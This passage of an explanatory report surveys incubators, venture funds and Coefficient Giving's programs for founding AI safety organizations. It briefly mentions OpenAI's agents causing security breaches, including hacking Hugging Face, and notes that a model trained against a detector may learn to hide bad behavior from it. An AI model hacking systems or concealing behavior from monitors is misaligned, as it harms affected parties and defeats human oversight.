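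Mehta concluded that outsiders struggle to build tools for safety research because the large AI companies soon release something equivalent. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had replaced one of his early systems and most of another. Any incubator that selects technical projects faces this problem, since a tool that looks useful in the application may be obsolete a year later. Mehta's own mistakes mattered too. He admitted showing his work to almost nobody and spending months on a platform when he should have been producing results.

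Mehta's later experience fits Hobbhahn's argument less well. He applied to METR, the testing group formerly called ARC Evals, but did not pass its work trial. He then did contract work and was considering advocacy. He had learned a great deal about running a technology company but had used up his savings, and when he wrote the post-mortem he was pessimistic about starting new organizations at all.

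### How much the program helped

Participants estimated that the pilot had sped up their work by about 11 months on average. After the online phase, 66% said their time in it had been at least three times as valuable as what they would have done instead, and 85% said the same after the London phase. By the autumn of 2025, Catalyze was telling job applicants that the program had either made an organization possible or saved its founders an average of 11 months.

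These answers show that people liked the program, and some gave specific reasons. Dhyani said he arrived with no idea how to build a company or a nonprofit. Francesca Gomez of Wiser Human valued the mentors' candid criticism, which she did not think she could have found elsewhere. Cecilia Callas joined to set up the AI Leadership Collective's fellowships, and within a few months had seed funding for an AI safety communications project.

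The estimate of 11 months is much harder to trust. Founders had to guess how long they would have taken if Catalyze had turned them down, and people who have just spent months on something intensive tend to think well of it. The founders were also hoping to raise money through Catalyze's contacts. The increase from 66% to 85% may not mean that the second phase was better, because Catalyze and the participants had both decided who should stay for it, and those who left were probably less satisfied.

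Even if the 11-month figure is right, saving time is only useful if the organization then does something worthwhile. That head start would have been valuable to Apollo, but for Coordinal it may just have meant failing sooner, which is still a benefit when the alternative is another year of unpaid work.

Catalyze could get better evidence with little effort. It rejected most of its 200 applicants, some of whom must have come close to being accepted. Two years later, it could ask those people whether they had founded an organization, how much they had raised, and whether the organization still existed, then compare their answers with participants' answers. The comparison would be imperfect, since the selectors presumably preferred stronger applicants, but it would be more informative than participants' guesses.

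### Whether incubators favor familiar ideas

Before the pilot, a commenter named Joe gave Catalyze Impact a long list of concerns, though he liked the idea of the program. He agreed that a good world would contain more AI safety organizations, but wrote that helping people start them would not necessarily make the world better, because organizations differ enormously in their effects and some do harm.

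Joe worried mainly that an incubator would not lead founders to start the most valuable organizations. Those are probably among the hardest to create, because they depend on ideas that few people share and that are difficult to explain. An incubator makes every kind of organization easier to start, which he compared to lowering all the branches of a tree, after which people still pick the lowest fruit. Founders would keep choosing work that matched existing jobs, common skills and funders' tastes.

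Short deadlines would make this worse, because a team that has six months of funding and needs a convincing plan by the end cannot spend five of them discovering that its first idea was wrong. Joe thought such a team needed about two years of guaranteed funding to explore at all. He also criticized Hobbhahn's advice that junior groups begin by repeating or extending other people's work, because it left out a third option, spending the time understanding the problem better. Catalyze replied that some of his points were valid and that it would consider them.

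The cohort gives his prediction some support. Several of the eleven were doing work that was unusual in AI safety, such as recording mouse brains or modeling maternal bonding. But two of the others worked on AI control, an agenda that Redwood Research had already developed, and two wanted to automate safety research. After the merger, those four became the three organizations that Catalyze later presented as its most promising.

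Mehta reached a similar view as an applicant for funding. He thought that nonprofit funders preferred people with research credentials and ideas that everyone already agreed on, while investors wanted security products. He is not a neutral witness, because one of those funders had just turned him down and he considered his own subject neglected. The sample is also too small to distinguish Joe's explanation from the simpler one that mouse brains and adaptive theories were worse bets.

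Another commenter asked what would stop a new safety organization from turning into a company that races to build more powerful AI, as some people think the leading AI companies did. Someone else objected that Anthropic had always intended to build large models. Catalyze said it would select people for their values and help them write charters and choose investors that made such a change harder. A third commenter suggested keeping an option to buy each organization for a billion dollars, so its founders would have less reason to make it worth more.

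### Incubators with more money behind them

By the autumn of 2025, Catalyze Impact was hiring its second and third employees, preferably people living near San Francisco, and planned to open an American office. From 2026 it intended to run several programs a year, each aimed at a particular gap in the field. In 2023 the team had written about researchers without jobs, but it now said that money was available and talented founders were scarce, which was closer to what the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project had found in its surveys.

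By then other organizations were running incubators too. BlueDot Impact's Incubator Week helps people who already know a subject find a project worth starting, and accepts both nonprofits and companies. Constellation, a research center in Berkeley that houses more than 25 organizations, set up an incubator that at first accepted founders who did not yet have an idea, as well as new teams testing one. They could join at any time of year and stay for four months. The incubator gave them a desk, introductions and a chance to meet co-founders.

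Constellation has since replaced this with a six-month Founders Residency, which is much more selective about how far along teams are. It takes three to six teams that have already decided what to build and have tested the plan with people who know the area. Constellation directs anyone still exploring to a separate fellowship, because it thinks they already have plenty of support. For the residency, Constellation charges nothing, takes no shares and provides no money. It expects most teams to arrive with funding, and can introduce the others to funders who make grants of $250,000 or more. The first cohort it has advertised runs from 11 January to 2 July 2027.

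A residency of this kind skips the stage that gave the two earlier incubators the most trouble, matching founders with ideas. It should therefore have a better record than they did, but largely because teams with money and a tested plan would often succeed without its help. Constellation's strongest claim is about location. A founder who works three days a week in a building full of AI safety researchers may meet a first employee at lunch, and will probably hear sooner if the plan is bad.

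Two of the newer incubators belong to BlueDot Impact and Kairos, which have much more money than Catalyze had for its pilot. BlueDot reports having raised $71 million. Kairos, founded in mid-2024, supports university groups and runs SPAR, a program in which newcomers do research with a mentor. It had three employees in January 2026. Later that year it announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years, nearly 80 times what Catalyze had requested for its pilot. Most of its announced plans are to expand existing programs, but some of the money will go toward an incubator called Kairos Labs, due to open in early 2027.

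Kairos Labs will help with all kinds of projects, but its staff think the biggest gap is in non-technical ones led by people who know the field well and share its aims. In April 2026 they argued that AI safety now lacked generalists who can organize and run things more than it lacked researchers. They hope to make it much easier to set up a nonprofit and to give founders close, practical support. A separate team will take on short projects itself when an opportunity might pass before anyone could start an organization.

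Kairos has some advantages that Catalyze lacked. SPAR alone received 6,000 applications in its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, so Kairos's staff can watch people work before encouraging them to found anything. The staff identified about 80 people who had taken full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations after going through Kairos's programs. But that record is in helping people into jobs, and Snodin's team also had a good record in a related activity when it began incubating.

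Kairos's dependence on one funder could make Joe's problem worse. Coefficient Giving's staff did much to shape the strategy behind Kairos's new plans, and many of the organizations that Kairos Labs starts will eventually have to ask Coefficient Giving for money. Kairos therefore has good reason to choose founders Coefficient Giving will like. This may save some founders from working for months, as Mehta did, on a proposal that was never going to succeed, but it leaves founders with unpopular ideas one fewer place to seek support.

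## Incubators and funds that invest in companies

Founders who cannot rely on Coefficient Giving can instead start a company and sell part of it to investors. In 2021, Leung and her colleagues argued against a Y Combinator for longtermism. By 2025, Geoff Ralston, Y Combinator's president until 2022, was running the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund, which invests in young companies working on AI safety or security.

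In *How profits can drive AI safety*, Ralston compared AI safety work to cybersecurity, which he described as a $300 billion industry. Companies buy cybersecurity, whether or not they care about the safety of the internet as a whole, because customers don't trust a business that keeps losing their data. If AI buyers behaved the same way, safety companies could draw on far more money than donors provide. Ralston's figure is about 750 times what Coefficient Giving gave to AI safety in 2025, although cybersecurity took decades to grow that large.

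Austin Chen of Manifund gave further reasons in June 2026, when he announced a new incubator in *Surplus* (2026). He argued that customers quickly show a company whether its product is useful, and that shares let it reward its staff well if it succeeds. He also expected charities to have a lot of new money from Anthropic employees and the OpenAI Foundation, and noted that US charities can buy from companies and invest in them. This last argument partly undercuts the one about customers, because a charity that spends donors' money on a tool for other people to use may keep paying even if the tool isn't much good.

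Investors can also decide quickly. Surplus closed its applications on 24 June and promised answers by 1 July, while some AI safety funders take months. But Manifund's regrantors could make a grant of similar size just as fast, so speed depends more on how a funder makes decisions than on whether it gives grants or buys shares.

### Money now for shares later

Most of these programs use a SAFE, or "simple agreement for future equity". The investor pays now and receives shares later, when the company sells shares to new investors at an agreed price (a priced round). This spares both sides from deciding what a company with no product is worth. They agree only on a valuation cap, the highest valuation at which the early money can convert into shares. Y Combinator's *The SAFE* explains that in the standard version, the fraction of the company sold equals the investment divided by the cap.

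The Safe AI Fund invests $100,000 with a $10 million valuation cap, according to McKay's *Former YC President, Geoff Ralston, Launches Fund for "Safe AI" Startups*. At the cap, that buys about 1% of the company. If new investors value the company at less than the cap, the fund's money converts at their lower price and buys more than 1%.

The new investors' shares then dilute everyone else's. Preqin's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company* lists a $15 million round in July 2025 for AIUC, which insures AI agents, at a valuation of $57.43 million including the new money. The new investors therefore bought about 26% of the company. Someone who held 1% just before a round like that would hold 0.74% afterward, worth about $424,000 on paper, more than four times the original $100,000.

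| Program | Standard investment | Share of the company | Valuation this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe AI Fund | $100,000 | about 1% | $10 million |
| Surplus | $100,000 | 5% | $2 million |
| Entrepreneurs First | $125,000 | 8% | about $1.6 million |
| Fifty Years' 5050 program | none | none | none |

A founder gives up five times as much of the company to Surplus as to the Safe AI Fund for the same money, but Surplus also provides an office and a three-month program. At the Safe AI Fund, Ralston offers weekly meetings, introductions to investors and help with applying to Y Combinator. Ignoring dilution, Surplus breaks even on a company eventually worth $2 million, whereas the Safe AI Fund needs one worth $10 million. A fund that holds 1% stakes therefore has a strong reason to prefer problems with a large market.

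### Whom the programs choose

Entrepreneurs First, a London investor, chooses people before they have a company. In May 2024 its co-founder announced a cohort for "def/acc", or defensive acceleration, which means building technology that protects against major threats (Clifford (2024), in *Introducing def/acc at EF*). Participants spend 12 weeks looking for a co-founder and an idea, much as they would at Catalyze, and then an investment committee decides whether to back them. Under its current terms, Entrepreneurs First gives each participant £6,000 at the start and takes nothing if it decides not to invest. Teams that move to San Francisco can get another $125,000 through a SAFE with no valuation cap, on terms that match the best given to any other SAFE investor.

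The venture capital firm Fifty Years, which led Apollo's seed round as 50Y, accepts people at an even earlier stage. Researchers can join its 5050 program while finishing a doctorate or working full time, because the sessions take only three or four hours a week for 13 weeks. The program is free and the firm takes no shares. In the autumn of 2025, Fifty Years ran AI tracks in the United States and, with a government research agency, in Britain. It counts 340 participants and 78 companies across all its cohorts, but the companies it lists are mostly in other fields, such as DNA sequencing or building cargo ships with sails. This record is good evidence that the firm can turn scientists into founders, but much weaker evidence that it can do so in AI safety.

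Halcyon Futures looks for accomplished people. Mike McCormick, a former partner at a firm managing more than $1 billion, founded it as a nonprofit in 2023 and later added an investment fund. It advises senior people who are thinking of changing careers. Because it makes grants as well as investments, it can support good plans that will never make money. It also takes on less experienced people through MATS, where it asks for strong technical skills and rough ideas rather than finished pitches, according to MATS's *Ross Matican & Mike McCormick (Halcyon Futures)*.

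Seldon Lab, run by Finn Metz and Esben Kran in San Francisco, is closer to Y Combinator. It invests in teams and helps them choose a problem, find customers and raise more money. Its first batch in 2025 was by invitation only, and six teams presented at the end of the second batch in April 2026. Donors can invest in Seldon Lab itself through Manifund. If it makes a profit, their share goes back into their Manifund accounts, and they can spend it on other projects.

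Surplus wanted about ten founders for its first program, mainly to build software such as forecasting tools, websites that explain AI, and job or funding platforms. Chen raised $1.5 million for it. He would consider a grant for a committed nonprofit, but wrote that he would try to argue its founders out of being one. A commenter pointed out that about half of his example projects were nonprofits or were run like nonprofits inside a company. The objection is fair because many of the people who would benefit from these projects would never pay for them.

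Such programs may also attract a different kind of person. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd argued that people who worry most about catastrophic risk tend to be skeptical and cautious, while investors prefer founders who take risks and build quickly. He wanted the field to compensate by recruiting more people like those founders. Wiblin and Lempel had instead worried that the field would lose careful people.

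### How they think about harm

Clifford, who had helped lead the negotiations for the summit at Bletchley Park, wrote that society can either "blunt the spear" by restricting dangerous technology or "strengthen the shield" by building better defenses. He preferred the shield and called defensive technology "close to a free lunch". That is plausible for detecting pandemics, but some defensive technology can make people less safe. One of his examples was missile defense, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit in 1972, partly because they feared that each side's defenses would lead the other to build more missiles.

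Ralston began from the view that AI will keep accelerating and asked how to make it safe along the way. In *Accelerating Safely*, he was open to almost any subject, from detecting new pathogens to software for negotiating treaties, but promised to be very selective about people and ideas. He told TechCrunch that he would not back fully autonomous weapons, according to Briefly's summary of the interview, *Former Y Combinator president Geoff Ralston launches new AI 'safety' fund*.

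Metz and Kran listed the ways their second batch could fail, including that some companies might drift from the most important safety problems. They wrote that the program would then still produce several competent teams making tools related to AI security, just with less impact. They treated drift as wasted potential, not as a downside risk. An investor has little financial reason to worry about harm to other people.

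### Luthien becomes a company

When Dhyani joined Seldon's second batch, he had to turn Luthien from a nonprofit into a company, because Seldon invests in exchange for future shares and a nonprofit has no shares to sell. Luthien also cited the growing number of programmers using coding agents, and its founders thought grants came too slowly for such a fast-changing market. Another reason was that they were still waiting for the US tax authority to confirm that donations would be tax-deductible.

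Dhyani set up a Delaware public benefit corporation. Donors had given to a nonprofit, so the founders contacted every supporter and settled case by case what should happen to the money. Unlike Apollo, they did not need to buy any technology from the nonprofit, because they had assigned their work directly to the company when they incorporated it.

Luthien's founders said their approach was similar to Apollo's, but it had weaker safeguards. Luthien's charter allowed an outside body to elect a mission director, but the founders postponed the appointment without setting a deadline. Apollo had filled the equivalent seat with Kokotajlo. Luthien's founders relied instead on signed pledges and on shares that carried seven votes each. If all other shares carry one vote, the founders keep a majority until they own less than an eighth of the company. This protects the mission from investors, but founders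 who are running out of money could still abandon it if they receive an attractive offer for something else.

These safeguards were needed only briefly. Seldon Lab listed Luthien among the companies pitching at its demo day on 16 April 2026, and Luthien closed months later. Luthien had got into the program by becoming a company, but it did not have a business that could survive, and Dhyani went back to donors to fund Separatrix.

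### What the companies have raised and sold

Kidd credited Halcyon with helping to launch seven organizations. Goodfire, AIUC and Lucid Computing are companies. The other four are nonprofits:

- Transluce builds tools for examining AI systems.
- AVERI promotes independent audits of AI companies. Its founder is Miles Brundage, who wrote the 2017 career guide for 80,000 Hours.
- Fathom works on AI policy.
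- Seismic tries to make the public more aware of AI's risks.

Founder Lodge's *Halcyon Futures* quotes McCormick's profile, which claims more than 20 new organizations and over $300 million in later funding within two years. One very successful company could account for much of the $300 million, so the total is hard to interpret without a breakdown by organization.

Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools, raised $50 million from investors including Anthropic less than a year after it was founded (Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*). In February 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* names the Mayo Clinic and Microsoft among its partners. It also reports that Goodfire's researchers halved the rate at which a language model made things up, and found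 new biological markers of Alzheimer's disease by studying a model trained on biological data.

It is unclear how much of this Halcyon made possible. Neither announcement names Halcyon as an investor, but both name only some of the investors, and Halcyon could have helped with a grant or advice instead. Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, was already an experienced founder. Work-Bench, one of Goodfire's investors, had known him for more than eight years and had backed his previous company. Ho could probably have raised money without Halcyon, though it may have made him more likely to start a company in this field.

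OpenAI became interested in Goodfire after its own models caused security breaches in the summer of 2026. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that Sam Altman spoke with the startup several times while his staff investigated the breaches. OpenAI considered paying at least four times Goodfire's February valuation. A sale could put Goodfire's tools to use where they are badly needed, but other developers and outside auditors might lose access to them.

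AIUC sells business insurance for AI agents. Fortune (2025) reported that Nat Friedman's firm NFDG led its $15 million round and that Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, also invested. In February 2026, AIUC sold the AI voice company ElevenLabs a policy, backed by traditional insurers, that covers leaked data and financial losses caused by an agent's false statements (TBPN Digest, *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs*, 2026). AIUC also published a standard with 50 requirements for AI agents, which gives companies seeking certification a reason to add safeguards the law doesn't require.

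Fortune did not mention Halcyon among AIUC's investors, but this is weak evidence that Halcyon did not invest. Fortune also did not mention Ralston's Safe AI Fund, which he says has invested in AIUC.

Adding these programs' records together would be misleading, because the same company can appear in several of them. One example is Lucid Computing, which sells technology that lets a customer verify which country an AI model is running in. The technology could also help governments enforce limits on exports of AI chips. Kidd credits Halcyon with helping Lucid start, Ralston's fund has invested in it, and it was in Seldon's first batch. Each of the three may have helped the company.

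The people behind the programs also invest together. Startup Intros' *Halcyon Ventures* lists Ralston and Clifford alongside Halcyon's fund in a $4.2 million round for the startup Asymmetric in January 2026. A founder therefore has fewer independent judges to convince than there are programs, and a second investor's support may mean little if the first recommended the startup to them.

Seldon reports that its first batch, which also included Andon Labs and Workshop Labs, raised more than $10 million and sold to Anthropic and xAI. When a commenter on Manifund asked what difference the program had made, Kran said Seldon was responsible for at least $565,000 of direct investment that the companies would not otherwise have received, which is less than 6% of the $10 million. He also said that Workshop Labs credited Seldon with the success of its funding round, and that Seldon had blocked a predatory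 investor who had perhaps a 40% chance of destroying one company's mission within two years.

The 40% is Kran's guess, and the companies have more reason to thank a supporter than to play down its help. But his answer is more useful than the total because it separates what Seldon did from what happened to the companies it worked with. He also admitted Seldon had less influence on the companies' strategy because their founders had strong opinions.

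### Whether profit changes the mission

The critic who had argued with Kidd about MATS also thought that encouraging more young people to found AI safety organizations would usually end badly. He expected many of these founders to make "vaguely safety-adjacent RL environments" and sell them to the large AI companies. An RL environment is a set of simulated tasks in which a model practices and is rewarded for doing well, so it can help the company that buys it build more capable AI. He guessed that this would make things worse, but he was not confident.

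His underlying point is that customers stop going to a restaurant that serves bad food, but they may be delighted with a safety company's product that makes AI more dangerous, because most of the risk falls on other people. Sales are therefore a poor guide to whether the company is doing good, and much depends on whether its founders understand the problem well enough to turn down profitable work.

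Kidd replied that he knew of only two such startups from AI safety, Mechanize and Calaveras, compared with about 150 organizations that promoted AI safety. The critic answered that the business had only recently become very profitable and offered to bet that many more would appear within a year or two. Kidd's ratio also counts all organizations as equally important, although one company that sped up AI research could outweigh many small groups that each did a little good.

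Commercial pressure can also shift a company's work without completely changing its business. Goodfire is putting more effort into using interpretability to train models. This could give developers much better control over what a model learns. It also makes models more useful, which is what most customers pay for. One technical risk is that a model trained against a tool that detects bad behavior may learn to hide the behavior from the tool.

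One common safeguard is to become a public benefit corporation. AIUC is one, and SignalBase's *Goodfire Raises $150M Series B* describes Goodfire as another. Kran said Seldon had helped companies in its first batch do the same. This status legally protects directors who turn down a profitable deal that would harm the mission, but it does not require them to turn it down. In Delaware, shareholders of a private company can sue over how directors balance profit and mission only if together they hold at least 2% of the company. A fund with a 1% stake could not sue alone, and an investor whose SAFE has not yet converted has no shares.

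Mission-minded investors can make founders less dependent on people who care only about returns. Juniper Ventures, which invests in AI safety companies, joined Goodfire's 2026 round. But a company that keeps growing usually needs more money than such investors have. General venture capital firms led both of Goodfire's large rounds, and they will expect a good price if someone offers to buy the company.

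The best argument for these companies is that some customers want protection. ElevenLabs chose to insure its agents, and OpenAI turned to Goodfire because it did not understand why its models had misbehaved. Better monitoring and security could also help against worse failures than the ones customers had in mind.

Customers, however, are most willing to pay for protection against losses they would bear themselves. A company can insure itself against a leaked database, but it has little reason to pay for a small reduction in the risk of human extinction, which insurance cannot cover. Ralston also wrote that existential threats from misaligned AI were unlikely to be solved by purely profit-driven work and would need public investment and sustained research. His fund and Halcyon both support the Alignment Project, AISI's grant program for research that may never have a paying customer.

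## Coefficient Giving, from caution about new founders to a public call for them

AI safety research that no customer will pay for still depends on donations, most of which come from Coefficient Giving. In 2023 it was wary of funding people who wanted to start AI safety organizations, but in 2026 it publicly called for such founders and said it might give the largest projects more than $200 million each.

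### One grantmaker and a higher bar

Ajeya Cotra explained the earlier policy in September 2023, in a comment on Hobbhahn's *There should be more AI safety orgs*. She said Coefficient Giving wanted to spend more on AI safety and would be excited to fund some new organizations. But she warned that someone who started an organization after reading the post might not find it easy to get money from her.

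One reason was that she was the only person at Coefficient Giving who worked mainly on grants for technical research, so any large proposal for a new research group would come to her. She had started making grants in November 2022, the month FTX collapsed, and spent her first few months on applicants who had lost FTX funding, most of them academics. Renewals and referrals had taken up much of her time since then. She had not invited open applications, because she could not have kept up with them.

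Her other reason was that new organizations, particularly those with younger and less experienced founders, had often led to "complications" that did not arise when Coefficient Giving paid for academic research or a career change. It therefore had a "different and higher bar" for funding someone to start an organization than for funding the same person to do a doctorate, for example.

Coefficient Giving had no settled policy on new research groups, so Cotra had to think through each proposal from scratch, which took time she didn't have. Her lack of time in turn made it harder to settle a policy. She said she was very uncertain about the whole question and might change her mind after more thought.

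Cotra did not say what the complications were. Hobbhahn had suggested in the post that some earlier grants had made funders conservative. Coefficient Giving's large early grant to OpenAI may have done harm, since OpenAI became one of the leading developers of the technology that safety researchers worry about. Redwood Research had tried to grow fairly quickly and then shrunk again, but this had at worst disappointed its funders, and Hobbhahn thought Redwood was mostly a success. Cotra mentioned neither case, so it is unclear how much of the higher bar came from fear of harm and how much from ordinary trouble with inexperienced managers.

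Her caution probably affected other funders too. A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund wrote in the same discussion that most other funders in the movement lacked either the expertise or the nerve to back technical projects that Coefficient Giving had not funded. The manager expected the fund to favor independent researchers and existing grantees over most new organizations, and wasn't sure that Coefficient Giving was trying very hard to hire.

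### Open calls in 2025

By February 2025 Coefficient Giving was inviting applications for technical research. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) announced about $40 million over five months, with more available if the applications were good enough. Applicants began with a 300-word summary and could expect a reply within two weeks. A decision on a full proposal would take roughly two months.

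Grants would typically be between $50,000 and $5 million, and people could apply for money to start a new research nonprofit. But these applications would still need more checking and "have a higher bar than other grants." The staff also warned of a high bar in three of the 21 research areas they listed. One of the three was entirely new approaches to making superintelligent AI safe, so a founder who wanted to start a nonprofit to pursue such an approach had to meet both standards.

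Coefficient Giving was also taking applications for policy work. *Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP* lists research projects, training programs and support for existing organizations among the work the funder might support. New organizations fall under a general category for other projects. A separate call covered training and other work to build the field, with grants averaging about $300,000, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Open call*.

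These calls let founders apply without an introduction, which Cotra had been unable to offer. The technical team made more than $150 million in grants during 2025, nearly four times what it had first planned to spend through its open call. But the separate standard for new organizations had remained in place after Cotra stopped working alone.

### Recruiting founders directly

On 1 December 2025, Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient Giving's work on AI governance and policy, wrote that perhaps most activities that would help with advanced AI had no significant project working on them. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (2025), he blamed this mainly on a lack of promising applications. The gaps he named included better reporting of AI incidents, technology for verifying international treaties, and software that would stop thieves from copying a company's AI models.

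He proposed to fill the gaps through active grantmaking, in which the funder starts the process instead of waiting for an application. For example, if the staff decide that the world needs a better system for reporting AI incidents, they first work out what an organization would have to do to provide one. Then they look for someone who could run it, who may never have considered it. Finally, they try to persuade that person to take the money, and adapt the plan to the founder's strengths and opinions.

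Rethink Priorities had tried much the same approach in 2023, but could promise its founders only a few months' pay. Founders recruited by Coefficient Giving can expect it to fund a plan it helped write, which should attract people who already have good jobs.

Muehlhauser said that Coefficient Giving had done this several times, in his opinion with great success, but he did not name the organizations. He also said it took much more staff time than judging applications, so he wanted to hire recruiters to find founders. He offered $5,000 to anyone who referred a successful candidate.

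The method also weakens a safeguard against funding bad projects. A grantmaker who reads a stranger's proposal can first ask whether the project should exist. One who has planned the project and spent weeks persuading a founder to leave a job has already decided that it should, and may be slow to notice a mistake. The founder can still object, but has just accepted a large sum to go ahead.

Coefficient Giving soon began to replace open applications with active grantmaking. It closed its call for governance proposals on 25 January 2026. According to the closing notice, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*, staff would spend less time on the call and more on finding and filling gaps themselves. This made it harder for founders to apply with policy ideas that staff had not already identified.

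### Navigators and Project Tailwind

Coefficient Giving's own incubator, Navigators, was taking applications by June 2026. It pays people to study a problem for six months to two years and then propose an organization to solve it. Coefficient Giving's *Navigators Incubator* describes the ideal result as an ambitious grant, a strong founding team and a clear way to grow the project to $10 million or more.

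Participants can apply alone or in teams of up to three. Coefficient Giving aims to match their current salaries, up to a cap, and pays for research costs. It expects most participants to need about a year. It does not promise to fund the resulting plan, which has to go through the normal grant process. Participants who find no suitable project get help finding another job.

Rethink Priorities had wanted to test an idea very similar to Navigators, the "founder in residence" that Austin Chen doubted. Navigators may work better because it begins with a narrower subject. The first group will work on AI security, such as preventing the theft of AI models or detecting AI systems running without permission. Coefficient Giving wants people who have protected secret government facilities or worked on security at large technology companies. It says that having founded an organization and having thought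 deeply about existential risk are useful but not necessary. The Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project had looked for people with both backgrounds and found fewer than 25.

Project Tailwind is a broader call for founders. Coefficient Giving launched it in September 2026, probably around the 9th, the date of the last edit to the home page of *Project Tailwind* (2026). Applicants can choose from a list of projects or bring a better idea. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out three levels of funding:

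| Level | Amount | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2 million | 9 to 18 months | Develop an idea, build a team and test the approach |
| Seed | $2 million to $20 million | 18 to 36 months | Launch an organization and expand it |
| Scale | $20 million to $200 million or more | Not fixed | Back an exceptional founding team, or expand a group with a strong record |

The smallest of these grants is twice the maximum a Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project fellow could request in 2020. Apollo's startup grant of about $1.5 million, unusually large in 2023, would fall within the lowest level. The $143,200 that started Timaeus would be too small to qualify, so people who want to try something for a few months will probably still need regrantors.

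Founders can move up a level before the full period ends. Someone whose idea is going well after three months of pre-seed funding can apply for seed funding immediately. This should help founders whose first funding is too small, as Mehta's was. Tailwind also encourages salaries high enough to compete for the best people.

Promising applicants submit a proposal, and the strongest can go straight to a short meeting with the staff. Coefficient Giving promises a quick decision after the meeting, but it does not promise to answer every applicant. It automatically rejects proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI and those its software identifies as written by AI. It can fund public benefit corporations but does not expect to fund other companies, though it may pass good ones on to investors.

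Coefficient Giving is also looking for founders through talent scouts, a reward for referring a successful founder, and workshops with other organizations, all announced in *About Project Tailwind*. It wants "philanthropic founders" who care more about solving large problems than about making large profits. Its staff think many people now working at the leading AI companies could do more good by starting something of their own.

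Coefficient Giving does not appear to have announced any Tailwind grants by early December 2026. In the same period, it granted $160 million to Resolution and an initial $10 million to Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, to set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. These grants give some idea of what it wants. Both went to groups led by people with outstanding records, whom Coefficient Giving might have funded without a public call. Tailwind will add more if it finds good founders whom the staff did not already know.

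### How spending grew

Tailwind opened when Coefficient Giving's spending was already rising very quickly. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the post that announced the program, gives these totals for technical AI safety, security and field building:

| Year | Money committed | Compared with the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | |
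| 2025 | $351 million | 2.1 times |
| 2026 | On track for over $1 billion | More than 2.8 times |

The series does not include 2023, but Hobbhahn's estimate for all funders that year suggests Coefficient Giving gave well under $100 million. The totals also seem to leave out most policy work, which may be why the broader figure for 2025 is about $400 million.

In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI work, slightly more than in all of 2025. AI safety has also become a larger share of its giving. Berger (2026) reported in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that the organization directed more than $1 billion to all causes in 2025, about a third of it to AI work. In 2026 the same kinds of AI work will make up about half of an expected $2 billion.

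Much of the increase went to organizations the staff already knew, so the growth in spending overstates the growth in support for new organizations. Redwood Research, which was shrinking in 2023, got $36 million in November 2025, and grantmakers have since recommended more than $70 million for its next two years. Epoch got a three-year renewal of $68 million, more than twice what it had received over the previous four years. Coefficient Giving said its staff had often encouraged such groups to ask for more money, for example to buy computing power or raise salaries. Renewing a good grantee also takes less time than finding a founder.

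### The donations everyone expects

Coefficient Giving gave two reasons for spending faster. One was that transformative AI might arrive within a few years. The other was that a lot of new money might soon reach the field, and organizations need time to hire and plan before they can use it well. A grant made now is therefore worth more than the same grant two years later.

Most of this money would come from people who own shares in AI companies. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at that price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Its 5,300 employees can also donate shares, and the company adds up to three more for each share they give. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares, or about $75 billion, into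 a public benefit fund.

Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that AI wealth would create $370 billion in new charitable assets. If donors spent 10% of that each year, they would give away $37 billion annually. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, used roughly the same yearly figure in an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. He said this was less than a tenth of all US giving, but equal to the yearly spending of four or five Gates Foundations.

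Only part of it will go to AI safety, since many of the donors care at least as much about global health or animals. If AI safety received 5%, that would be almost $2 billion a year, nearly twice what Coefficient Giving expects to spend on it in 2026. Berger said he had "basically no idea" how much would come through his organization, because the individual donors would decide for themselves. But Cari Tuna said in a conversation published by Stanford PACS (2026), a research center on philanthropy, that people other than her and Moskovitz already provided more than $200 million of Coefficient Giving's funding in 2025.

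The money may also arrive late or not at all. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until the spring of 2027. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes the founders' pledge as "voluntary, revocable." Its value also depends on the share price. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, notes for a strategy meeting, Chen (2026) asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose around 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted reported an estimate of 10% from Claude but would have guessed higher. A fall of that size would reduce the founders' pledge to about $22 billion.

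That would still be far more than the field spends now, but new organizations could struggle if they had hired for a boom. The field had a similar shock when the FTX Future Fund collapsed. Chen suspected that Moskovitz and Tallinn also had a lot of money in AI companies. If so, a crash could hit the old and new donors at the same time.

Relying on the shares is a problem even if they keep their value. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argued that independent scrutiny of AI was coming to depend on the value of the companies under scrutiny. Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, one of two groups that OpenAI brought in after its agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The dependence is indirect, because Redwood does not need to please OpenAI's shareholders to get its grants. But a group that persuaded a government to slow AI development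 might reduce the wealth of its own donors.

### Too few people to give it away

In the post that launched Tailwind, Coefficient Giving said that staff time was the main limit on how much it could do, much as Cotra had said in 2023. Money does not limit its work at present.

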